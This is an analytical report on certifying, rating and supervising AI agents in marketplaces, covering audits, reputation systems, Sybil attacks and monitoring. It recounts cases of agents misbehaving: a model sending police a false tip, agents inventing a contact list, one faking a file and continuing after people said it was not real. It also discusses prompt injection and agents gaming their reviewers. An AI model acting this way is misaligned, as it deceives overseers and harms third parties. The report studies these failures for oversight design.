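An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's system for managing AI rather than any particular agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two stages, in which an auditor first reviews the system's design and then examines how well it operates. The certificate is valid for three years, with annual audits, according to the *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page of the certification body SQS. A company could replace an agent several times in that period and keep its certificate, provided that it managed each replacement properly.

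Both schemes still appear small, though their exact size is uncertain. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists certificates for 16 management standards, including 1,474,118 for quality management and 96,709 for information security, but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. Some certificates for that standard may still have existed, since ANAB had granted its first accreditation for it in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits under both schemes. The consultancy BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide.

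The best evidence for AIUC-1 is a series of announcements. KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms with a certified AI capability. BlackLine, which sells financial software, could still call itself the first in its field in November 2026, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Customers can look up some certificate holders in a public registry, to which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 in June. The number of auditors is also growing. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November, and the standards company BSI also offers audits, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

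Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. A company might certify a cautious agent that answers questions and then advertise the badge beside an agent that spends money. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls. Certified companies receive a detailed audit report as well as the badge, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which is itself certified. The clinic should ask for that report and for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

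### How much a clean test record proves

The report might show that the agent passed 3,000 tests without a failure. To see how much that proves, suppose that each test is independent and that the agent fails each with probability *p*. The chance of *n* tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians reject failure rates that high with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows:

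*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. If each failure sent a $400 payment to the wrong account, the losses would total $400,000. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%, or 1,600 failures in a million uses.

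This calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. An auditor who notices only half of them can rule out only rates above 0.2%, rather than 0.1%. A payment over the limit is easy to notice, but a comparison service that claims to have checked twenty shops after checking two could pass the audit unless the auditor inspects its activity.

Repeated attempts make a passing result weaker evidence still. An agent that fails once in 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. If its developer could run the full set fourteen times and publish the best result, the chance of at least one run without a failure would be about 51%. Fixing faults between attempts is sensible, and AIUC's process allows for it, but the final test should use fresh cases. Otherwise a developer may correct the agent's behaviour only on the cases it failed and leave the underlying weakness.

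### When test results stop applying

The bound applies only if the tests resemble the agent's later work, and an attacker will try to make that work different. Suppose one product description in 100,000 contains wording that always makes the agent pay the wrong account. A random set of 3,000 descriptions would probably include no such wording, so the agent would pass. An attacker who discovered the wording could put it on every page the agent was likely to visit. The agent's failure rate on those pages would be 100%, even though its average rate on ordinary pages was tiny.

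Auditors can search for such weaknesses by attacking the agent themselves. This is often more useful than adding random tests, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to the result. Even after 3,000 failed attacks, a more skilled attacker or a different method may still succeed. Tests can also be too similar. If an auditor makes 3,000 cases by changing the prices and brand names in 30 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests.

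An update to the model can invalidate the results of even well-chosen tests, because the new version may fail in cases where the old one worked. If an operator releases a new version every week and the auditor tests once a quarter, about twelve of every thirteen versions go untested.

A new counterparty can have the same effect even if the agent hasn't changed. The clinic's shopping agent could pass every test with other retailers and still misread what Northside's agent means by "delivery date".

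Tests against a fixed list of rules can also miss harms that nobody thought to forbid. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about seeing someone who matched the description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms in general. An auditor who checked only the listed prohibitions might have passed the agent.

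### Continuous tests and earlier expiry

An auditor can detect changes sooner by testing throughout the life of a certificate, although rarer failures take longer to find. Suppose it sends the comparison service 100 test requests a day. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the auditor has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the chance is 39% on the first day and about 92% after five days. The requests should look like those of real customers, because a dishonest operator could give better service to anyone it recognised as an auditor.

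The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from a trade association in formation that develops certificates for agents, proposes tying each certificate to a combination of model version, instructions, tools and safety controls. A change to any of these could require a new examination, and every certificate would expire after a set time even without a change. The association also wants the server that issues an agent's permissions to check the agent's certificate first. An agent with an expired certificate could still compare prices but lose access to patient records.

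An audit scheme could require a short automated test after a minor change, such as a corrected spelling mistake, and a full audit when the operator replaces the model or gives the agent a new power, such as making payments. Repeating the full audit after every minor change would be wasteful. The operator should have to report every change so that the auditor can choose the right test.

### Joint tests

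Certifying two agents separately does not show how they will behave together. In a joint test, the auditor would let the shopping agent and Northside's sales agent complete a purchase in a simulated shop, then check whether the right printer arrived at the agreed price and date. The auditor could repeat the test with missing details, delayed messages and a seller that lied. Such testing would have a good chance of revealing the confusion over delivery dates.

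Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impossible as their number grows. One hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so running 3,000 tests on each pair would take almost 15 million tests. There are also 161,700 possible groups of three, and each agent may change before the testing is finished. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

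A marketplace could instead test each new agent with a varied panel of, say, twenty counterparties. Some would be honest agents from different developers, and others would be careless or hostile. This would keep the number of tests manageable, although the panel might not represent unusual partners. The marketplace could also test the most common and most valuable combinations separately. It could do this more easily than an outside auditor because it knows which agents trade with one another and can require them to take part, which nobody can do on the open internet.

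### Who checks the certifiers

Both working schemes let the applicant choose its auditor, so an auditor that fails too many applicants may lose business to a more lenient one. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

AIUC has an additional conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, helps applicants prepare for the technical tests, runs those tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. Schellman, the auditor, points out that it only carries out assessments, which provides some separation, but it relies on AIUC for both its accreditation and the technical results. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses.

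That argument is reasonable for large losses, such as a stolen customer database, but weaker for small or hidden ones. If a comparison service makes the clinic overpay by $80, the clinic may never notice, and then the insurer will receive no claim.

ISO/IEC 42001 has an advantage because an independent accreditation body can examine the certifier. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) describes a separate standard on the competence and consistency of firms that certify AI management systems. AIUC-1 may gain some outside scrutiny from a partnership with the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, which governs the SOC 2 standard for service companies. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership in October. An outside body would provide a stronger safeguard if it could examine AIUC's tests and withdraw its approval.

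The nonprofit Partnership on AI recommends regular checks of auditors' competence, public registers, peer review, complaint procedures and published disciplinary decisions. Auditors might also have to carry insurance against their own mistakes. An overseer could also test certifiers of AI agents directly by secretly submitting some agents with known faults. A certifier that approved many of them would lose its accreditation. TRUSTe, a certifier that often checked nothing, would probably have failed such a test quickly.

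Changing who chooses the auditor would address the conflict more directly. A marketplace could collect fees from every applicant and assign auditors at random, so that no auditor gained customers by being lenient. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that separate bodies should build the system, test it and write the standard. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that even separate, licensed verifiers have a conflict if developers select and pay them, and recommends compulsory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money. The insurance proposal concerns the developers of the most powerful models. To set a sensible price for insuring a small comparison service, an insurer would need enough information about past losses, which a new agent would not have.

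## Reputation scores built from past dealings

A certificate describes how the comparison service behaved in an auditor's tests. The service's customers learn how it behaves in ordinary use, and a marketplace can turn their reports into a reputation score that the clinic's agent can check before choosing a service.

A reputation score needs persistent identities, because the marketplace has to attach each report to something lasting, such as an account or a public key. A service that used a new key for every customer would never build up a record. Reviewers need lasting identities too, because twenty good reports are weak evidence if one person may have written them all.

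### Turning reports into a score

The beta score is one of the simplest methods. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed it in 2002, and work on agent markets still cites it, including *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026). An agent with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones scores

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting every agent with one good report and one bad one. The result estimates the chance that the next dealing will go well.

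| Good reports | Bad reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The formula gives a $5 sale the same weight as a $5,000 sale, so a seller could earn a high score by selling cheap cables and then cheat customers who buy expensive servers. The score also reacts slowly to changes in behaviour. If an agent with 500 good reports switched to a model that failed every customer, 55 of them would have to complain before its score fell below 0.9. A marketplace can give old reports less weight, but then an agent that cheated can repair its score by waiting.

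### Weighting reports by who makes them

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina devised in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from agents that others trust. Each agent divides its trust among the agents it has dealt with, in proportion to its good dealings minus its bad ones. The software then calculates every agent's standing, *t*, repeatedly until the numbers stop changing:

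*t*(*j*) = 0.8 × Σ *c*(*i*, *j*) *t*(*i*) + 0.2 × *p*(*j*)

Here *c*(*i*, *j*) is the share of agent *i*'s trust that goes to agent *j*, and Σ adds up these contributions from all agents. The last term gives a fixed amount of standing to agents that the system's founders chose to trust from the start. The founders can change the 0.8 and 0.2.

Suppose the founders trust only agent A. A gives three quarters of its trust to B and one quarter to C, and both trust only A. Agents D and E belong to a swindler and trust only each other. The second column of figures shows what happens if D then behaves well towards C and wins half of C's trust.

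| Agent | Standing at first | Standing after D wins half of C's trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0.08 |

At first, the swindler's agents gain nothing by praising each other. Once C trusts D, the swindler's agents have a combined reputation of 0.18, twice C's own. Adding another thirty false agents would not raise that total, because it depends on how much trust comes from outside the group.

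EigenTrust's founders have considerable power, since all reputation ultimately comes from the agents they chose to trust. The system counts a negative balance as zero, so it can't distinguish a known cheat from a stranger. For teams of language-model agents, *DRF* (2025) similarly gives more weight to ratings from agents with better reputations.

### Whether scores improve conduct

Reputation can make agents cooperate, at least in small groups without attackers. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 20 agents play games in which each could gain by exploiting the others. When the agents could rate one another, gossip and choose their partners, 93% cooperated by the end of one game, compared with 9% without the reputation system. Removing only the gossip reduced cooperation to 90%, so direct experience mattered much more.

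The results are less clear when sellers know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows more than a driver. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), reputation made one type of seller overcharge less but sell more unnecessary treatment. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers because the buyers' agents did not punish them, and an accurate score likewise will not help the clinic if its agent ignores it.

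### Sybil attacks

In a 2002 paper that Reid and colleagues cite as the classic account, John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many participants. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Even if a system required every identity to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, someone with thirty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could pass as thirty participants.

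The beta score has no defence against good reports from false customers. An agent with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones scores 3/12, or 0.25. If its owner creates 30 false customers and each adds a good report, the score rises to 33/42, or 0.79. If the marketplace traces all 30 to one principal and counts them once, the score falls to 4/13, or 0.31. A rule against rating one's own agents would bring it back to 0.25.

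False customers can also damage a competitor. If an honest shop has 9 good reports and 1 bad one, 30 false bad reports would lower its score from 0.83 to 0.24.

### Discarding a bad record

The owner of the agent that scored 0.25 can even more easily abandon that identity and register a new one. A new agent has no reports and scores 0.50, twice the old agent's score.

A marketplace can remove this advantage by starting newcomers lower. If it replaced the 2 in the formula with 10, a new agent would score 0.10 and the agent with 2 good reports and 8 bad ones would score 0.15, so a new identity would no longer help. However, an honest newcomer would need eight good reports in a row to reach 0.50. It might struggle to get them, because established agents attract most customers and so most new reports.

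### Praise and criticism in agents' reports

A score can also be too high when agents do not report bad experiences. Suppose 80 of a service's 100 customers were satisfied. If everyone reported, the service would score 0.79, but if half of the dissatisfied customers said nothing, it would score 0.88.

Reid and colleagues warn that language models favour praise over criticism when they pass on reports, and cite Ren and colleagues as evidence. In one of Ren and colleagues' scenarios, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme and could gossip about one another. A program that classifies the tone of text rated about 90% of the gossip as positive.

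This is weak evidence of a bias. About 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so most of them may have deserved praise. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also notes that the experiment included altruistic agents from the start. To show a bias, researchers would have to compare how often agents report the good and bad conduct they see. The main experiments used only GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old.

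Other experiments make the concern more plausible. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each sharing the important parts with the next. Emotion faded, especially negative emotion about moral wrongs. In a separate test with a news article, only about 9 of 26 details survived on average. An angry, specific complaint might therefore become mild and vague, although real reports would rarely pass through so many agents.

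Agents may also be less likely than people to dispute a judgement somebody has made. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared agents' threads on Moltbook with people's threads on PTT, a Taiwanese forum. Among threads that began with a judgement of somebody absent and received relevant replies, someone challenged the judgement in 21.3% of the agents' threads and 65.1% of the people's. But the agent sample had only 61 threads, and the two forums discussed different subjects. If agents do have this tendency, both unfair criticism and undeserved praise would be more likely to go unchallenged.

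A marketplace could ask every buyer's agent the same factual questions after each purchase, such as whether a printer arrived on time and whether the seller charged the agreed price. Reputation scores would then depend less on which experiences agents chose to mention and how they described them.

### The ERC-8004 registry

The largest public test of reputation for agents so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon after on two others. The standard has one registry for identities and another for feedback. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use in May. In the feedback registry, anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent with a number and a label. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and feedback on the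 three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of the flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
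| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, thirty false reports would cost about eight cents in fees on Base. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The scores mean little because reviewers used the same field for ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's summary is a plain average, so a single extreme number can ruin a well-reviewed agent's score.

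The share of flagged reviewers is less certain. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source does not prove common control, since one company may fund many unrelated users, and the method would miss a careful attacker who funded each account separately. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

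The standard's designers expected other services to filter the feedback and envisaged a system for rating reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that this system did not yet exist. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received only $0.70, but that is 259 times the cost of manipulating a score. Registered identities can also be transferred, so a swindler could buy an agent with a good record instead of earning that record.

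Registrations have continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October, but the May figures suggest that many of these may not be working agents.

### NANDA and scores based on payments

Project NANDA at MIT is developing a registry that many institutions would run together. According to Reid and colleagues, it would record each agent's accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents, among other signals. Shared control would prevent any single owner from distorting the ratings for its own benefit, but it would also leave no operator responsible for their accuracy. The signals would come from agents' reports about one another, so Sybil attacks would remain a threat.

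Payments are harder to fake than opinions if the money has to go to someone else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to rate services without reviews. Suppose the clinic has paid a delivery firm $50, and another buyer has paid the same firm $30 and a comparison service $200. The comparison service gets a score of $30 through this connection, the smallest of the three amounts. If the other buyer is a swindler who owns the comparison service, he loses only the transaction fee on the $200, but he must give the delivery firm $30 to create the connection.

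Ramji and colleagues tested the idea on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 through x402, a payment system for software. For 23.6% of buyers, the researchers' preferred version gave its top rating to the new service the buyer used next. A ranking by number of customers did so for 3.7%. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the preferred version's ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts similar customers.

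That protection is still cheap to overcome when buyers spend little. The average buyer in the full data had spent about $37, and 20% of that is less than $8. Repeated payment is also only indirect evidence of quality, because the clinic might keep paying a poor service whose faults it has not yet noticed. A new service with no connection to the clinic's existing suppliers gets no rating. The researchers work for Circle, which issues the digital dollars used in most of these payments, so the company benefits if such payments become a basis for trust.

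AgentValve limits possible losses instead of ranking services. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust in total to a swindler's group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, however many identities the group contains. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the limit held against 10,000 false identities. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a common payment, which is reasonable when buying a printer but far more than the median x402 payment of one cent.

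### Four defences against false identities

When Reid and colleagues published their study in August 2026, they knew of no working reputation system that both resisted Sybil attacks and encouraged negative reports. Four defences could make false identities more expensive or easier to detect.

| Defence | Main cost | Privacy | Effect on honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood: one basic credential per human being | Checking each person once | May require identity documents or body scans | Excludes people who cannot pass the check |
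| Agents bound to a principal | Checking each person or company and keeping the link up to date | Can reveal which agents share an owner | Adds paperwork but needs little capital |
| Deposits | Money that each participant must lock away | Needs no name | Excludes people with little money |
| Detection of linked accounts | Continuous analysis and appeals | Requires data on payments and behaviour | Costs nothing to join, but may discount honest reviews |

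Proof of personhood would force the owner of the badly rated agent to find thirty real people instead of creating thirty accounts. He could still pay them, as sellers already pay people for false reviews. If each person charged $20, the attack would cost $600 instead of eight cents. The method works poorly for companies, because a company is not a person and may employ thousands of people.

Binding agents to principals deals more directly with the thirty false customers, and it lets one owner run many agents openly, as Moltbook's owners do, with an average of about 88 each. Names need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that only authorised parties could see an identity, or that a credential could show only that a real person is responsible. A marketplace that wants to count each principal once needs slightly more information, such as a pseudonym shared by all of a principal's agents.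 It would also have to decide whether two companies with the same owner count as one principal, because if they count separately, swindlers would register more companies.

Deposits deter fraud only if the marketplace catches it often enough. If each fraud earns a seller $400 and the marketplace catches half of them, the deposit must exceed $800 before cheating loses money on average. A large retailer can afford that, but a student with a new comparison service may not be able to. Somebody must also decide who forfeits a deposit, and a malicious customer could use false complaints to make honest sellers lose theirs.

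Detecting linked accounts is the easiest defence to add to an existing system, because honest participants do not have to do anything. It is also the least certain, as the doubts about ERC-8004's flagged reviewers show. A marketplace could give suspicious reviews less weight instead of deleting them, and restore their full weight if the reviewers prove they are independent.

The right defence depends on the size of the purchase. For a one-cent search, limiting each principal's influence may be enough, since checking every reviewer would cost more than the search. For the $389 printer, the marketplace could hold the clinic's payment until the printer arrives. A new shop could then make its first sale without a reputation or a deposit, though it would have to wait for its money.

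## Monitoring, intervention and audit logs

A reputation score changes only after an interaction has ended. A supervisor watching a running agent may be able to stop a bad interaction before it finishes, or at least keep the agent from repeating it. Who can do this depends on which of the three governance tiers the agent works in.

| Measure | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
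|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | The organisation, for every agent | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform for what passes through it | Each organisation for its own agents and for what strangers' agents may do on its systems |
| Human approval | The organisation's staff | Each organisation's staff; the platform can require it for large deals | Each organisation's staff; a counterparty can ask for approval but may not know whether a person gave it |
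| Automated review | The organisation, for all actions and messages | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform for shared traffic | Each organisation, for its own agents and the messages they receive |
| Monitoring of many agents together | The organisation | The platform, or a body that the members appoint | Nobody sees the whole; hosts and payment companies see parts |
| Suspension or shutdown | The organisation, for every agent | The operator can shut an agent down; the platform can exclude it | The operator can shut an agent down; others can only refuse to deal with it |

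### Limits that software enforces

Once set, a spending cap or a list of approved payees needs no reviewer. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping how many sub-agents may run at once, how often they may call other programs and how much computing power they may use. These caps limit the damage from faults nobody has diagnosed yet.

Privacy rules, like budgets, are unreliable if only the model enforces them. Mireshghallah and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, had models summarise meetings between several parties and told them explicitly what to keep private. The models still leaked private information about 40% of the time.

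One remedy is to keep the information away from the model. The clinic's agent could write an order with a placeholder for the delivery address. A separate program would check whether the agent may give the address to this shop, then fill it in. The agent could not leak the address because it would never see it. This method suits addresses and card numbers, but it does not work when the agent has to read the information, as it does when summarising patients' letters.

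In another method, the agent writes a short program for the task instead of handling the data itself. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any transfer to a destination without permission.

Even well-enforced limits cover only what somebody foresaw and could state precisely. A $400 spending cap blocks a $450 purchase but allows a bad printer for $390, so a person or system has to judge the purchase itself.

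### Human approval of consequential acts

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 50 actions a day, or 500,000 in total. A reviewer who spends 2.4 minutes on each action can check 200 in an eight-hour day. The company would need 2,500 reviewers to check everything, or one for every four agents, which would defeat much of the purpose of using agents.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that software handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, unfamiliar or uncertain. The company needs 25 reviewers if 1% of actions require human review, and 75 if a broader rule raises that to 3%. Price and reversibility are better criteria than the agent's stated confidence, because language models' confidence estimates are often inaccurate.

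A review team large enough for the expected number of requests may still be too small in practice. If 25 reviewers can handle 5,000 requests a day but receive 5,500, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After ten working days, it equals a full day's work for the whole team, and managers will want faster approvals. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or hiring more people.

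It is hard to tell from approval rates whether reviewers are overloaded. If they approve 99% of requests, the agents may be performing very well, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the requests. People tend to over-trust automated output, and repeated requests wear down their attention. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, partly to maintain those skills.

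They also suggest planting known errors among the requests. Suppose the company plants 50 bad orders, and reviewers catch 48 when they have plenty of time but only 30 at their normal pace. The normal workload then accounts for 18 of the 20 missed orders, and more staff would help. To catch the other two, reviewers need better information or training. The test is less informative about faults unlike those the company planted.

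Approval is harder to organise for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list its possible tasks in advance. Reid and colleagues consider reviewing each plan the agent makes, or treating the agent like an apprentice whose authority grows with its record. But nobody can hold an agent accountable as they could an apprentice, and its record has to be long to prove much. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test records, a failure rate of 3% is still plausible after 100 faultless purchases, and a new model would largely reset the count.

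### Random checks

Sampling is a cheaper way to supervise the actions that nobody approves individually. If a company checks each action with probability *s*, and an agent misbehaves *k* times, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*

At a sampling rate of 1%, an agent that misbehaves 20 times is caught with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Share of actions checked | Reviewers needed | Caught after 1 misdeed | Caught after 20 | Caught after 100 |
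|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 125 | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 250 | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every misdeed they check. If they recognise only half, checking 10% of actions catches no more misdeeds than checking 5% perfectly, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 misdeeds falls from 88% to 64%.

Checking a sample of an agent's actions suits small, repeated faults. If a company checks a random 1% of actions, it catches an agent on its hundredth misdeed on average. By then, an agent that overcharges a customer by $2 each time has taken $200, which the company can refund, but an agent that sends $400 to a thief each time has lost $40,000.

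A company can use the same staff more effectively by checking riskier actions more often. With 25 reviewers, it could examine all of the day's 1,000 largest payments and still check 0.8% of everything else at random. The random checks are worth keeping because they can reveal harm in actions the company wrongly considered safe.

### AI reviewers and the errors they share

A second model can read all 500,000 actions and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose that 1% of the actions are bad, and that the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It would flag 4,500 bad actions and 9,900 good ones. Reviewing these would take 72 people instead of 2,500, but the model would miss 500 bad actions each day.

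Some evidence suggests that models can judge text about as well as people do. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Choosing the better answer is also a different task from detecting an agent's error, such as paying the wrong supplier.

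The 90% catch rate may not hold if the reviewer and the agent have the same weaknesses. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Kim and colleagues' finding that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer also supports this concern.

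A company's supervision can look better than it is when its AI reviewer shares the errors of the agents it checks. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of errors in general tests but only 40% of those made by the company's agents, because it uses the same model as they do.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions caught each day | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Bad actions missed each day | 500 | 3,000 |
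| Actions sent to people | 14,400 | 11,900 |
| People needed | 72 | about 60 |

With shared errors, six times as many bad actions get through, but the human reviewers have fewer alarms to review. A manager who watched only the number of alarms might conclude that the agents had improved.

The company can tell the two cases apart by having people check a random sample of the actions the AI reviewer passed. If ten people checked 2,000 of these a day, they would find about two errors a day in the first case and twelve in the second.

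Using a reviewer from another developer should reduce shared errors, though it would not remove them. Where possible, the reviewer should also check evidence that did not come from a model, such as the invoice or the manufacturer's price list. A simple program can compare the amount paid with the amount on the invoice without any bias towards the agent's answer.

Reid and colleagues also warn that an AI reviewer may defer to the agent it judges, and that an agent trained to earn high scores from the reviewer may learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. The company should therefore keep the reviewer's scores out of the agent's training.

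### Patterns across many agents

Some harm is visible only when someone looks at many agents together. Suppose a malicious web page persuades 1,000 of a company's agents to pay $20 each to the same account. Random checks on 1% of actions would find about ten of the payments, and if each went to a different reviewer, each reviewer might record a minor mistake. A program that grouped payments by recipient would show 1,000 first-time payments to one account.

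Tracing a false belief to its source requires a record of which agents influenced which. Reid and colleagues recommend an interaction graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from one agent to another that read its output. If 40 agents describe a shop as an approved supplier, the arrows might lead back to two comparison services, and from both to the shop's own page. The company could then correct all 40 agents and stop treating their claims as 40 independent opinions.

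The graph has to include shared files as well as messages, as a case from mid-2025 shows. Four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents have their own computers and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as evidence that the list existed.

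The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list was not real. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Reid and colleagues argue that a label on each file, stating who created it and on what evidence, would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. Using agents from more than one developer did not prevent the error from spreading.

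Researchers have also tried to detect such influence automatically. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on graphs of the messages between agents to find agents that an attack had taken over. The system then cut those agents' links to the others. They reported that this recovered more than 40% of performance under prompt injection. However, they could see every message in their test systems, whereas a marketplace operator can see only the traffic that passes through the marketplace.

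A graph also doesn't show when agents act alike without influencing one another. If a manufacturer recalls a popular printer, 2,000 agents that use the same AI model may all order the same replacement from one shop within a minute. No arrows connect these agents, because they all responded to the recall independently. The shop would need to monitor total orders to notice the surge.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat group behaviour as the main problem. They argue that many agents with complementary skills could together develop abilities that none has alone, so tests of individual agents would miss the danger. They propose confining agents to sandbox economies, markets whose connections to the human economy people can control. Operators would monitor these markets for groups of agents with unexpected joint abilities, and circuit breakers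 would automatically interrupt dangerous activity.

Their earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), proposes that automated overseers watch transactions and refer difficult cases to people. Neither paper tests its proposals. A sandbox is easiest to build where one company or platform already controls the connections. On the open internet, an agent that finds the sandbox too restrictive can trade elsewhere.

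### ColorEcosystem's interim supervision

Until ColorEcosystem has its central auditor, Wu and colleagues would rely partly on behaviour-based supervision, in which manufacturers act against services that have already behaved badly. They accept that this approach inherently lags behind the bad behaviour, but value its minimal cost.

Both claims are plausible. If a store has 100,000 services and ten of them attract serious complaints each day, the manufacturer can investigate those ten instead of examining all 100,000. But a harmful service that has 1,000 users and acts 50 times a day for each of them will have taken 150,000 actions if the manufacturer removes it after three days.

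The delay is tolerable for spam or a bad lunch, because users notice the harm and can recover from it. It is much less acceptable for stolen passwords, because users may not notice the theft for months. A manufacturer that relies on this method should therefore start by limiting new services to actions it can reverse.

An ecosystem with good audits would still need behaviour-based supervision, because a service can change after an auditor has approved it. Wu and colleagues, however, treat this supervision as a temporary substitute for audits.

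### Circuit breakers and cooling-off periods

A company that detects a problem still has to act before the agents do much more damage. If its 10,000 agents work around the clock, together they take almost six actions a second. They would take about 3,500 more actions in the ten minutes a person might need to assess an alarm.

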